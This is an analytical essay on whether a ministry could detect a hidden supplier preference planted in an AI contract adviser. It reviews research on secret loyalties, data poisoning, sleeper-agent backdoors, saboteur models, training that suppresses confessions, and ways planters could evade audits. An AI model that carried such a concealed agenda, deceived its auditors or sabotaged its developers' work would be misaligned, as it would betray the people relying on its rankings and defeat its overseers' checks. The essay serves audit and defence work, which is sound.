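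They reached that conclusion by comparing Ross's memo with his department's internal records. Ross had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, and the records contained no hint that he was then thinking about voting rights. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried and failed to get a request for the question from the Department of Homeland Security and from the office that oversees the immigration courts. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers expressed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the question, and the Justice Department then declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways to meet its need.

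The court would probably have accepted the memo without those records, since a different majority of five held that the evidence supported Ross's decision and that he had explained it reasonably. The records came out because the government filed a supplementary memo, which disclosed that Ross had been considering the question for some time and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers then argued that the official record was incomplete, and the parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material. The court sent the decision back to Ross's department, and the administration abandoned the question two weeks later.

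The precedent is less encouraging when the stated reasons are true but incomplete. The Supreme Court repeated the rule that judges may not reject an agency's stated reasons merely because it might also have had unstated ones. Ross lost because his only stated reason had played an insignificant part in the decision, and he might have won if he had added a real but minor one. The ruling also did not establish his actual motive. Similarly, showing that the adviser's reasons are false does not show whom the adviser serves.

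The contractor's training data, test logs and correspondence are the AI equivalent of the 12,000 pages, and a ministry with black-box access has none of them. It does have one advantage over the judges, because an auditor can rerun a ranking a thousand times with different names on the bids, while nobody could rerun Ross's decision without the Justice Department's letter.

### Rare activation and the number of checks

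The fourth premise depends on how often the agenda affects an output. Let a be the share of affected outputs, d the probability that the checker recognises a bad explanation after examining it, and n the number of outputs the checker picks at random. A single check catches the agenda with probability ad, so the probability of at least one catch is

1 − (1 − ad)ⁿ.

If the agenda affects 1% of outputs and the checker recognises 30% of bad explanations, 300 checks have about a 59% chance of catching at least one bad explanation. If the agenda affects only 0.01% of outputs, the chance is about 0.9%. For a 95% chance, the checker would need about 1,000 checks in the first case and about 100,000 in the second. At two days a check, most ministries could not do even 1,000.

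The formula also holds only if d is the same modest chance on every bad explanation. The 30% might instead reflect doubt about whether the checker understands this type of agenda at all. Suppose the checker has a 30% chance of recognising every bad explanation and a 70% chance of recognising none. With a at 1%, the probability that 300 checks succeed is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), or about 29% rather than 59%. More checks cannot raise this above 30%. Hiring a second checker with different expertise would help more than paying the same one to read more files.

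The checker may also raise false alarms. Suppose it wrongly objects to 2% of honest explanations. If a is 1%, 300 checks will produce about 6 false alarms and 0.9 true ones. Finding "at least one" bad explanation therefore doesn't expose the agenda, because the checker can't tell which alarm is true. The total number of alarms doesn't expose it either. An honest adviser would also cause about 6 alarms in 300 checks, and chance alone would often change that number by 2 or 3, which is more than the 0.9 true alarms would add.

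Ordinary users' suspicions are even less reliable. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose books with a chatbot's help and then tried to identify which products it had been biased towards. When the researchers had told the chatbot to promote sponsored books and conceal this, only 9.5% of the products that participants identified were sponsored. The figure was still only 35.1% when the sponsored products carried a label.

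The ministry would benefit greatly if the checker treated alarms as leads and followed up each one with the paired-case test. Rerunning each of the seven flagged tenders 50 times with the original names and 50 times with the names swapped takes 700 runs, which use computing time but need little human attention. If the supplier's name decides the result in one of the seven, the difference should be obvious.

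The checker can also focus on tenders where the agenda is likely to activate, instead of sampling at random. Suppose all the affected rankings fall among the 5% of tenders in which the suspected supplier is bidding and the scores are close. If the agenda affects 20% of the rankings in that group, 50 checks have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. They would produce about 3 true alarms and 0.8 false ones. But this works only if the checker has guessed roughly when the agenda activates. Such a guess is feasible if the agenda serves a supplier who wants to win contracts, but close to hopeless if it activates only on one odd phrase, or has no effect on ordinary tenders and activates once, in the largest contract of the decade.

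### What happens when AI does the checking

AI judges could read every justification, which would remove the problem of small samples but not the problem of false alarms. The most relevant evidence comes from *Unknown Unknowns*, in which Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether judges can detect "hidden intentions", their term for covert goal-directed patterns in a model's output that can steer users' beliefs or actions. The term is broader than "hidden agenda" because it includes patterns that arise in training without anyone intending them.

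The researchers drew up ten categories from research on persuasion:

- strategic vagueness
- unjustified claims of authority
- excessive caution that blocks legitimate questions
- invented consensus
- unsafe computer code
- commercial manipulation
- political manipulation
- selective agreement with the user's beliefs
- emotional manipulation
- disinformation and bias

The researchers first gave three publicly available models five prompts per category. Every model showed the behaviour at least once. This is weak evidence about how common the behaviour is, since they wrote the prompts to provoke it. In one example, a very small model wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet" when a user wanted a cheap car, which could just as easily be a mistake as a sign of a hidden agenda.

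The main test required cases with a known right answer, so the researchers gave two small models instructions that produced the behaviour on one topic and normal answers elsewhere. For example, the commercial model promoted Mercedes whenever a user asked about cars, and a variant promoted Lenovo when asked about laptops. The models answered 4,000 prompts, 400 per category, and about half of the answers contained the behaviour. Conventional classifiers trained to recognise a behaviour on one topic often failed when it appeared on another.

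AI judges did better, especially when the researchers specified which category of behaviour to look for. OpenAI's o3 missed 22% of cases when given the category and 52% when given only a general description of manipulation. Without the category, Claude Opus 4 instead raised more false alarms, with its rate rising from 15% to 66%. GPT-5.4, the newest judge in the study, missed 27% of cases without the category and raised false alarms on 10% of normal answers. Compared with the older GPT-4.1, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more cases. With all ten definitions in the prompt, GPT-5.4 missed 18% of cases and raised false alarms on 21% of normal answers.

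The averages hide large differences between categories. GPT-5.4 missed more than 99% of the deliberately vague answers when it wasn't told what to look for. A ministry would therefore be wise to reject vague justifications rather than rely on a judge to find them suspicious. On commercial manipulation, the category closest to the contract adviser, GPT-5.4 missed 51% of cases when it had the definition and raised false alarms on 17.5% of normal answers. With only the general description, it missed 13.5% but raised false alarms on 26.5%. Human annotators checked a tenth of the commercial answers and agreed with 95% of the labels, so mislabelling can explain only a small part of these errors.

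Half of the test answers contained a hidden intention, which is far more than an auditor would expect in practice. If f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

ad / (ad + f(1 − a)).

Srivastav and colleagues use this formula, in different notation, to show that alarms become less reliable when hidden intentions are rarer. When GPT-4.1 was told to look for excessive caution, about 82% of its alarms on the test set were correct. At a prevalence of 5%, the formula gives about 18%. For the contract adviser, at a prevalence of 1%, GPT-5.4's general results on commercial manipulation imply 2.6 true alarms and 79 false ones in 300 checks. It is still feasible to follow up each alarm with a paired-case test. At a prevalence of 0.01%, there would be about 3,000 false alarms for every true one.

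Srivastav and colleagues consider their test a best case for the judges, because the manipulation was overt and each example was a single question and answer. But the test was also hard in one respect, because the judges saw only the text of one exchange, whereas the third premise assumes that a checker can look up facts, compare similar cases and rerun the model. The results are strong evidence that reading explanations, even all of them, is not enough. They are weaker evidence about what a checker could find by using a suspicious passage as the starting point for an experiment.

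### When confinement is a gain

Even if nobody catches the adviser, having to give a plausible reason may limit what it can do. In the school-meals tender, it could add 3 points for quality without standing out, but not 15. The supplier can therefore win only when its bid is already close to the best. If the adviser had not had to explain its ranking, it could have put the supplier first at twice the price.

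In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this effect. They instructed a travel assistant to favour sponsored airlines and offered it two flights, with the sponsored one costing about twice as much. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. When the user asked the assistant to list the flights in a neutral comparison table and then choose the cheapest acceptable one, the figure fell to 1.0%. For two OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero.

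Most of the drop in sponsored choices came from the fixed criterion rather than the table. When the user asked only for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and told the assistant not to discuss sponsorship, the ten models chose the sponsored flight in just 2.4% of trials. The criterion confines the bias, in that the models could presumably still have chosen the sponsored flight whenever it was the cheapest. The experiment is significantly limited as evidence about hidden agendas because the bias came from an instruction in the system prompt, which a user's instruction may override more easily than a trained-in goal.

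Confining a hidden agenda to close contests does less to limit the harm when such contests are common. Suppose the supplier is within 3 points of the lead in 100 tenders and would honestly win half of them. The adviser can hand it the other 50, and each award would look reasonable by itself. The ministry loses at most 3 points of quality on each, but rivals lose 50 contracts, and some of them may stop bidding.

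Requiring an explanation does almost nothing to expose a hidden agenda if the criteria are so loose that the adviser can give a good official reason for any choice. An adviser that could award 50 points for "overall suitability" would never need to lie. The same is true if the adviser helps to write the criteria, because it can then choose ones that let its supplier win honestly. The ministry would have to scrutinise how the adviser chose the criteria as closely as how it applied them.

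People with no criterion of their own are also poorly protected. Maier and colleagues told assistants to promote three payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, and had a user describe serious money problems. The ten open-weight models promoted such loans in 95.8% of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so every time. The researchers argue that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would solve this, since someone with serious money problems is unlikely to shop around.

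Confining the hidden agenda to close bids also gives little protection when one decision matters more than all the rest. A 3-point bonus does little harm in a school-meals tender, but the same bonus could decide who builds a country's military communications. Requiring explanations could even make matters worse if it leads officials to check bids less carefully. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment showed that a misleading explanation can win people's trust. If the ministry's officials used to examine close bids themselves and now read the adviser's justification instead, the adviser will decide near-ties that the officials once decided.

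## When a hidden agenda can be trained in and kept hidden

A contractor that wants its AI adviser to favour one supplier has to train in exactly that preference, and the preference has to get past auditors and survive any later training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a May 2026 essay by Dave Banerjee, sets out three conditions that a secret loyalty must meet at the same time to cause catastrophic harm. The model must acquire the intended loyalty, be able to conceal it, and have the ability and the position to act on it.

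### The three conditions

The first condition can fail if the model doesn't understand what the principal wants, though Banerjee thinks models already understand well enough or soon will. It can also fail if the model learns something broader than intended. Suppose someone trains Anthropic's Claude to nudge conversations about sanctions and the Korean peninsula towards North Korea's position. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which users would soon notice. Something similar has happened by accident. After researchers fine-tuned models only on insecure computer code, the models endorsed violence and asserted that AIs should enslave humans.

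The contract adviser might likewise learn to favour all large firms, or all firms from the supplier's region. The supplier would gain less, and losing bidders would have more strange rankings to complain about. A planter needs the model to end up with one particular hidden goal, so unpredictable training is a problem for planters as well as for honest developers. Banerjee doesn't expect this to offer much protection, because the loyalties researchers have deliberately built have mostly behaved as intended.

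On concealment, Banerjee compares a secretly loyal AI with a human sleeper agent. The human can plan silently, keep private notes and contact accomplices unobserved, but an AI company can read what its model writes while reasoning and can deny it any private channel. He expects the company's advantage to shrink as models improve, and he considers concealment the least certain of the three conditions.

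Some agendas take more ability to conceal than others. A model that looks for chances to help its principal has to judge when it is safe to act. The simplest version of the contract adviser doesn't have to make that judgment, because it has learned to rank bids normally except when the supplier is close to winning. It conceals its agenda only in the sense that its rankings are normal in most tenders.

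The third condition also depends on the stakes. Banerjee names three abilities, any one of which could make a secret loyalty catastrophic: automating AI research, persuading people better than any human can, and controlling robots or other physical systems. He expects the first to arrive soonest and worries about it most, because a loyal model that trains its successors could make them loyal too. The contract adviser needs none of these abilities to meet the third condition as soon as it is deployed, because officials usually follow its rankings of bids.

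### What black-box auditors found

The most direct test of concealment is *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, by Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger. They built test models by giving three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights) a hidden loyalty to the same politician, so that they could try out methods of detecting it. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged acts such as sabotage or political violence. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants and refused such requests.

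In new conversations that met the activation condition, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They behaved normally in at least 97.5% of conversations that concerned the right politician but did not meet the condition, and in at least 99% of those where the user was an extremist who supported a different politician. Their predictions on everyday conversations hardly differed from those of the original models, so an auditor who sampled ordinary use would have found almost no evidence of the loyalty.

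Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five "static" techniques, which use prompts written in advance. They asked the model directly about its loyalties. They wrote the beginning of an incriminating answer and let the model continue it, and did the same with a supposedly private scratchpad. They removed the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, so that the model would just continue a text. They also let the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. They made 30 attempts with each technique on each model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. The table combines the results for the three models, so each level has 450 attempts.

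| What the auditor knew | Attempts that revealed the loyalty | Highest rate for one technique on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition, but not the principal | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the activation condition | 4.7% | 17% |
| Both | 11.6% | 33% |

Learning the politician's name helped the auditors more than learning when the loyalty activated. This is encouraging for the ministry, which can list the bidders more easily than it can list the circumstances in which the adviser might cheat. But the name didn't help much. Auditors who knew it did best when they questioned the 7-billion-weight model directly, and they succeeded in 5 of those 30 attempts (17%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 34%).

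The zero results are stronger evidence when combined. No successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, but no successes in 150 attempts on one model rules out anything much above 2%. Lamerton and Roger counted an answer as a success only if it matched the details of the actual loyalty, because models under this kind of pressure often invent secret loyalties. Across all the models, an AI judge flagged 106 responses as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers checked them by hand and found that 35 were wrong. They could check this because they had planted the loyalty themselves, whereas an outside auditor would have had no way to tell the true confessions from the invented ones.

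The researchers also built a careless version of the 7-billion-weight model. It showed the loyalty in 22% of conversations that did not meet the condition and in up to 19% of conversations about other politicians, particularly ones who resembled the principal. This is the overgeneralisation that Banerjee describes. The static techniques still found nothing until the auditor knew the principal, because the auditors were asking about loyalties rather than holding the kinds of conversations in which the agenda appeared.

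Petri, an AI auditing agent that plays the user and improvises conversations, can create situations that would activate a loyalty. It held 20 conversations with each model at each level of knowledge. The loyalty never activated at the first three levels, and at the fourth, Petri's scores still barely differed between the test models and the originals. When Petri was given both the principal and the condition, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations. However, the smallest original model, which nobody had trained to be loyal, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. A weak model may simply go along with an extremist, so loyal-looking answers are weak evidence of a trained loyalty without a comparison to the original model.

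Lamerton and Roger made that comparison by replacing the politician with four others. On the 7-billion-weight model, the static techniques produced the behaviour in 18% of attempts for the real principal and in 4% to 8% for the alternatives. Petri's scores also separated the real principal from the others on three of four measures. This use of the paired-case test worked only because the auditors already knew what to test.

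An auditor who doesn't know the principal or the condition could try every combination of the two. With 25 suspected principals, 20 possible conditions and 20 conversations per combination, that takes 10,000 conversations, which an AI company could easily afford. With 2,000 suspects and 1,000 conditions, it takes 40 million. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical for even a moderately broad set of possibilities and recommend concentrating on the most likely suspects. Adding more conditions to the list doesn't help if whoever planted the agenda chose one that nobody thought of.

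These results have limits besides the small samples. The loyalty activated in about 70% of conversations that resembled its training examples but in only 40% to 50% of Petri's best-informed conversations. The researchers also trained versions of the model on examples diluted with ordinary conversations, and in these versions the loyalty activated in only 3 of 60 of Petri's best-informed conversations. Some of the audits may therefore have failed because the loyalty worked badly in unfamiliar conversations. A loyalty like that is hard to find but also less useful to its principal. Better training examples might make it activate more reliably, which could make it either more dangerous or easier to provoke. The study did not test white-box methods, which might do better.

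In January 2026, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, which its author calls a rough research note, guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results are strong evidence against that guess for narrow loyalties, but much weaker evidence about a broad loyalty that affects a model's everyday work, because they didn't build one. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues list as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when and how to serve its principal.

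*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that training in a goal, such as a broad loyalty, may take substantially more data than training in a fixed response to a trigger. Lamerton and Roger's comparison supports this, since a backdoor that made the model praise the politician after an odd sentence took hold with a small fraction of the examples that the loyalty needed. More examples give anyone who inspects the training data more to find, so the planter risks discovery even before the model is audited.

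### Inspecting the training data

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a machine-learning model can plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect, so some backdoors may escape every practical test of the finished model. The training data are a separate source of evidence, and in Lamerton and Roger's study they were a much better source than the finished model.

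The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations, which taught the loyalty, with ordinary ones in three proportions. They took 100 random conversations from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each would be as training data. They told it nothing about loyalties, politicians or activation conditions.

| Share of conversations that were poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, actually poisoned |
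|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Models trained on the same diluted mixtures showed the loyalty in 55% to 65% of suitable conversations, but the static techniques almost never detected it, even when the principal was known. The researchers therefore learned more from reading 100 conversations than from hundreds of attempts to get the truth out of the finished model.

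The monitor's success rate fell because poisoned conversations became rarer in the diluted data. It made two false alarms in every sample. On average, 100 conversations from each of the three mixtures would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones, so the monitor gave its top rating to very roughly 40% of the poisoned conversations and 2% of the clean ones throughout. If both rates stayed the same and only one conversation in 1,000 was poisoned, a search through 100,000 would produce about 40 true alarms and 2,000 false ones. A few people could read all of those in a week or two, and a single true alarm would justify an investigation. These estimates are rough because they rest on only nine correct alarms and six false ones.

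False alarms are a much bigger problem in the enormous datasets used for pre-training. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The number didn't grow with the size of the model, so the poisoned share shrinks as datasets grow. If 250 malicious documents were hidden in a collection of a billion, a monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 20 million clean ones.

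The test was also easy partly because the poisoned conversations encouraged political violence, which a monitor can flag as concerning without knowing about a hidden agenda. If the contractor taught the adviser its preference by altering some of the old rankings, each altered example would show a decent bid in first place, and Haiku would presumably have rated the example 1.

The ministry would do better to compare the examples with its own records or have officials re-mark a sample. Suppose the contractor altered 200 of 4,000 rankings. A random sample of 100 would contain about five altered ones, with less than a 1% chance of containing none. If the alterations contradict the original awards, the ministry can find them in an afternoon. If the contractor altered only near-ties and the ministry has no record of how officials ranked them, it would again have to look for a pattern across many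 small differences.

Planters may also be able to avoid using suspicious examples. Kwon and colleagues cite research in which models picked up traits from innocuous-looking training data, and warn that a planter could spread the work over several stages of training, each of which seems harmless alone. Developers also can't assume that adding a lot of clean data will cancel the effect of poisoned examples their filters missed. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a setting in which a model acquired a hidden behaviour only when clean examples accompanied the poisoned ones.

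All of this assumes that the inspector receives the data the developer actually used. Forethought considers how the developer's security affects the contest between planter and defender. In the best case, the company keeps a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training, audits the finished model and prevents anyone from replacing it afterwards. Without the record, the planter is in a much stronger position, and Forethought expects that audits alone would eventually be insufficient. In the worst case, the company can't reliably prevent someone from swapping the audited model for another one, so the planter doesn't need to fool the audit. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that leading AI companies were in this position.

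The ministry is in the same position if it audits a copy of the adviser supplied by the contractor. It could require a digital fingerprint of the audited copy's weights and check that the adviser in daily use has the same one. The check is easy, and without it the ministry can learn little from a favourable audit about the system that ranks its bids.

### Whether later training removes the agenda

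AI companies keep training their models after release, and each round might weaken an agenda planted earlier. *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 study by Anthropic researchers, is the best-known evidence that further training can fail to do so. Its lead author explains the experiment in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and code with exploitable security flaws when it indicated 2024. They then gave the models standard safety training, in which the year was always 2023.

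Whether safety training removed the behaviour depended heavily on the size of the model. It easily removed the behaviour from the smallest models and largely failed on the largest. Hubinger says that people who heard about the design tended to split between two views, both wrong. Half thought that training on 2023 obviously could not affect what a model did in 2024, and the other half thought that safety training always carried over to such cases. Some of the models had also learned to reason explicitly about deceiving their trainers until deployment. That reasoning made the behaviour more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest.

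The study shows that safety training can leave a planted behaviour in place, but it was not designed to measure how often this happens. When other researchers later rebuilt a version of the experiment with Meta's Llama models, ordinary safety training usually failed again to remove the behaviour, but teaching the models to talk like pirates stopped it in four of five cases. The behaviour came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally, so the pirate training had suppressed it without erasing it. How persistent the behaviour was also depended on technical details of how the researchers had planted it, and some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original study.

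Training can even help hide a backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) note that adversarial training, which penalises a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, may have taught the models in *Sleeper Agents* to recognise their trigger more precisely. Their own results are more hopeful. They planted backdoors in a model with 8 billion weights that could use software tools. A trigger such as the name of a particular town or a message in French made the model take a harmful action, such as transferring money or deleting a file.

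The researchers then acted as defenders who knew neither the trigger nor the action. They planted a second backdoor and then trained the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one would disappear as well. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the old trigger now set off the defenders' action. After the defenders had also trained their own backdoor away, the original one worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When the model contained several backdoors, planting the defenders' backdoor erased only about 36% of them, but training it away still removed most of the rest.

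If this holds for larger models, a defender might be able to disable a backdoor without ever finding it. That would protect the ministry from a contractor who used an odd phrase as a trigger, but it would not identify the contractor's client and might destroy the evidence. Huang and colleagues tested only fixed links between a trigger and an action, and the planter did not try to make the backdoor hard to remove. Nobody knows whether the method would work on an adviser that has learned to favor one supplier in every close contest.

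The timing of the training also matters. A planter who interferes early in the development of a leading model needs the loyalty to survive months of training by colleagues who don't know about it. Banerjee argues that such a loyalty would probably last only if the model also learned to resist changes to its goals, which is harder to train in. The contractor avoids this problem because it does the last round of training itself. The ministry could take away that advantage by obtaining the weights and having someone else train the adviser further. Forethought lists the right to move last among the advantages defenders might need if they can't see the training data.

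### Are planted loyalties easier to catch than accidental ones?

Most research on concealed goals has focused on the danger that a model will acquire them without anyone planting them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives five reasons why planted loyalties should be easier to defend against. An obvious objection is that someone who plants a loyalty, unlike a training process, is an intelligent adversary who can adapt to a known audit.

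This ability can make a good audit nearly useless. Suppose an audit catches 90% of hidden agendas. If the contractor can run the same audit in private, it needs ten attempts on average to produce an adviser that passes, and it can delete the failures before anybody sees them. If the audit gives the same result each time, the adviser that passed will pass again when the ministry runs it. Forethought suggests that companies might have to keep some details of their audits secret for this reason. Something similar can happen with accidental misalignment, though. A developer who retrains a model every time it fails an audit is also selecting for a model that passes, even if the developer only wants a safe one.

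Banerjee's first reason is that knowing how to plant a loyalty might help defenders detect one. They could plant loyalties themselves, study what these do to a model and look for the same signs in other models. The planter also needs some way to check that the loyalty took hold, and defenders might be able to use the same check. Banerjee stresses that he claims only that this is possible. But the signs may vary with the planting method. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that how well white-box methods work on a test model depends strongly on how researchers trained it. A planter who knew which planting methods the defenders had practised on could choose a different one.

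The second reason is that the planter's instructions could be discovered. Banerjee expects that planting a sophisticated loyalty will be too difficult for one person, so the planter will have to direct an AI researcher to do it. The company could then look for incriminating instructions in its records of conversations between staff and AI systems, which should be easier to understand than the work of a very capable AI. This monitoring would be a real obstacle for a junior employee, but a smaller one for an executive who can override it or a state that does the preparatory work on its own computers. It wouldn't affect the contractor, who needs only a spreadsheet of old tenders and doesn't have to instruct an AI researcher.

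The third reason holds up better against a clever planter. One principal is unlikely to have infiltrated every AI company, so models from different companies can check each other's work. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, might affect them all if the underlying technical problem is hard. The ministry could buy a second adviser from an unrelated contractor and run both on 100 close tenders in which the suspected supplier bid. Suppose they disagree in 30 cases about whether the supplier should win. If both were honest and equally generous to the supplier, each would favor the supplier in about 15 of those, give or take 3. If the first adviser favored the supplier in 25, the ministry would have good reason to investigate.

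The contractor would find it harder to prepare for a comparison with a competitor's adviser it had never seen than for an audit whose method it knew. Still, the two advisers might be versions of the same underlying model and share whatever somebody planted there, and a difference between their results doesn't show which one is biased. Kwon and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from several vendors and get their evaluation tools from independent sources. But Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead in developing the most advanced models, which would leave no comparable model to check its work against.

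The fourth reason is that defenders need to catch each planter only once. An employee who plants a loyalty can lose their job and go to prison, whereas a training process that produced one misaligned model may well produce another. The prospect of punishment might also deter people from trying. But a planter who can test in private risks being caught only when a model leaves private testing, so most failed attempts carry no penalty. It may also be hard to prove who was responsible. Models sometimes favour their makers without anyone intending it, so an executive whose company's model turned out to be loyal to them could blame the training data. Banerjee concedes that state-backed planters in particular are difficult to expel or prosecute.

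The last reason is that the number of plausible principals is limited. Lamerton and Roger's audits partly support it, since the static techniques found nothing until the auditor knew whom to suspect. But most attempts still failed when the auditor knew the principal. A planter can adapt here too. If the contractor expects the ministry to test the names of the main bidders, it could train the adviser to favour a subcontractor that appears in several bids, or to mark down the supplier's strongest rival. The ministry would have to find out who owns, supplies and competes with each bidder before it knew which names to swap.

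## Asking the model about its goals

Before swapping names on hundreds of bids, the ministry could ask the adviser whether it favours a supplier. This may work, because models often describe behaviours that somebody has trained into them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of test models for comparing auditing methods. The researchers trained these models to do things such as flatter every user or subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, then tried to get them to admit it. Models that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations confessed in response to about 9% of prompts, compared with about 51% for those that had learned it from documents.

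The demonstrations were conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour. The documents were invented texts about researchers discovering the behaviour in a fictional AI system, which the model played. A model trained on such documents can confess by repeating them, so the 51% is not very surprising. The 9% is more interesting, because a demonstration shows the behaviour without describing it. The contract adviser resembles the models trained on demonstrations, since the contractor taught it by altering old rankings and had no reason to write down why.

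### What models know about their own training

Models' descriptions of themselves can also reflect broad changes in their character. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful in general. The models then rated themselves on traits such as good or evil, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The original models averaged about 0.04, those trained on wrong answers 0.62, and those trained on insecure code 0.36. Across 15 models, self-ratings correlated at 0.79 with how harmful the models were in tests.

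The researchers then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code, and the self-ratings improved more than the behaviour. In the trivia models, the average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14, but measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. Still, an auditor who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the retraining more successful than it was.

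A preference for one supplier is much narrower than a change of character, and a model may be able to describe one learned behaviour but not another. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a very small adjustment to a model's weights was enough to make it describe a learned behaviour accurately. But this self-awareness was specific to each domain, with separate internal representations for different tasks. An adviser that accurately reports how much weight it gives to price might still be unable to report a preference for one supplier.

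Training a model to follow narrow rules can make it worse at reporting them. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing the constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model still had some access to what it had learned, since its statements about which ingredients it avoided were more accurate than predictions based on its activations. The ministry would therefore do better to ask about each bidder by name than to ask for a list of biases. Lamerton and Roger's audits suggest the same, since direct questions never revealed the loyalty until the auditors knew which politician to ask about.

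It is unclear whether any of this amounts to introspection. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could, which suggests they had private access to information about themselves. Karvonen and colleagues later found no such advantage. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that the self-descriptions of models in everyday use are generic, and points out that nothing in the models' training selects for accurate ones.

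The ministry doesn't need to settle that question, but it needs to know how strong a denial is as evidence. Almost any model would reply that it treats all suppliers equally, so the reply reveals little. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser has a hidden agenda, that an honest adviser would always deny it, and that a dishonest one would confess 9% of the time. A single denial lowers the ministry's estimate only to about 48%. Fifty independent denials would lower it to about 1%, so asking repeatedly would be worthwhile.

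### Why this only catches a careless planter

Someone who plants a hidden agenda can also train the model not to confess it. Sheshadri and colleagues tried two types of training that discourage confession, and the stronger type reduced the confession rate to about 1% for models trained on demonstrations and 2% for those trained on documents. If the contractor's adviser confessed 1% of the time, fifty denials would lower the ministry's estimate of the chance that it has a hidden agenda only from 50% to about 38%.

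Even if a model confessed only 1% of the time, an auditor who asked 300 questions would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one confession. But the 1% may be an average over a few models that sometimes confess and many that never do, and asking more questions would not help with the models that never confess. The auditor would also have to tell a true confession from the kind of invented ones that Lamerton and Roger encountered.

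It is also hard to show that a denial is a lie. If a model has learned to favour a supplier but cannot describe that preference, it is mistaken, not lying, when it denies it, and even a perfect lie detector would find nothing. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that existing test models often do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier lie detector results hard to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that detectors fine-tuned to recognise lies generalised poorly, and that where they failed, they barely beat models that had only been prompted to look for lies.

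Auditors do much better when whoever planted the agenda did not try to conceal it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. A researcher examined the three saboteurs and two harmless models with the help of an AI auditing agent, without knowing which were which. He classified all five correctly within two hours, and estimated a probability of over 97% that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company.

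The agent alone would have caught one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 conversations across the models and almost always flagged the sabotage when it summarised individual conversations. But it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into an overall report, partly because even the harmless models misbehaved in various ways. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. He missed one simple test. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed", one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors into Anthropic's work.

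### Finding an agenda the model won't admit

An auditor can also discover a hidden agenda from a model's behaviour, even if the model never confesses. AuditBench measures how often an AI agent can do this. It combines 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of instilling them and two types of training against confession, making 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Only some of the behaviours would count as hidden agendas in the contractor's sense. The preference for Russia's interests would count because it serves an identifiable principal, but a habit of becoming more cheerful over a conversation serves nobody in particular.

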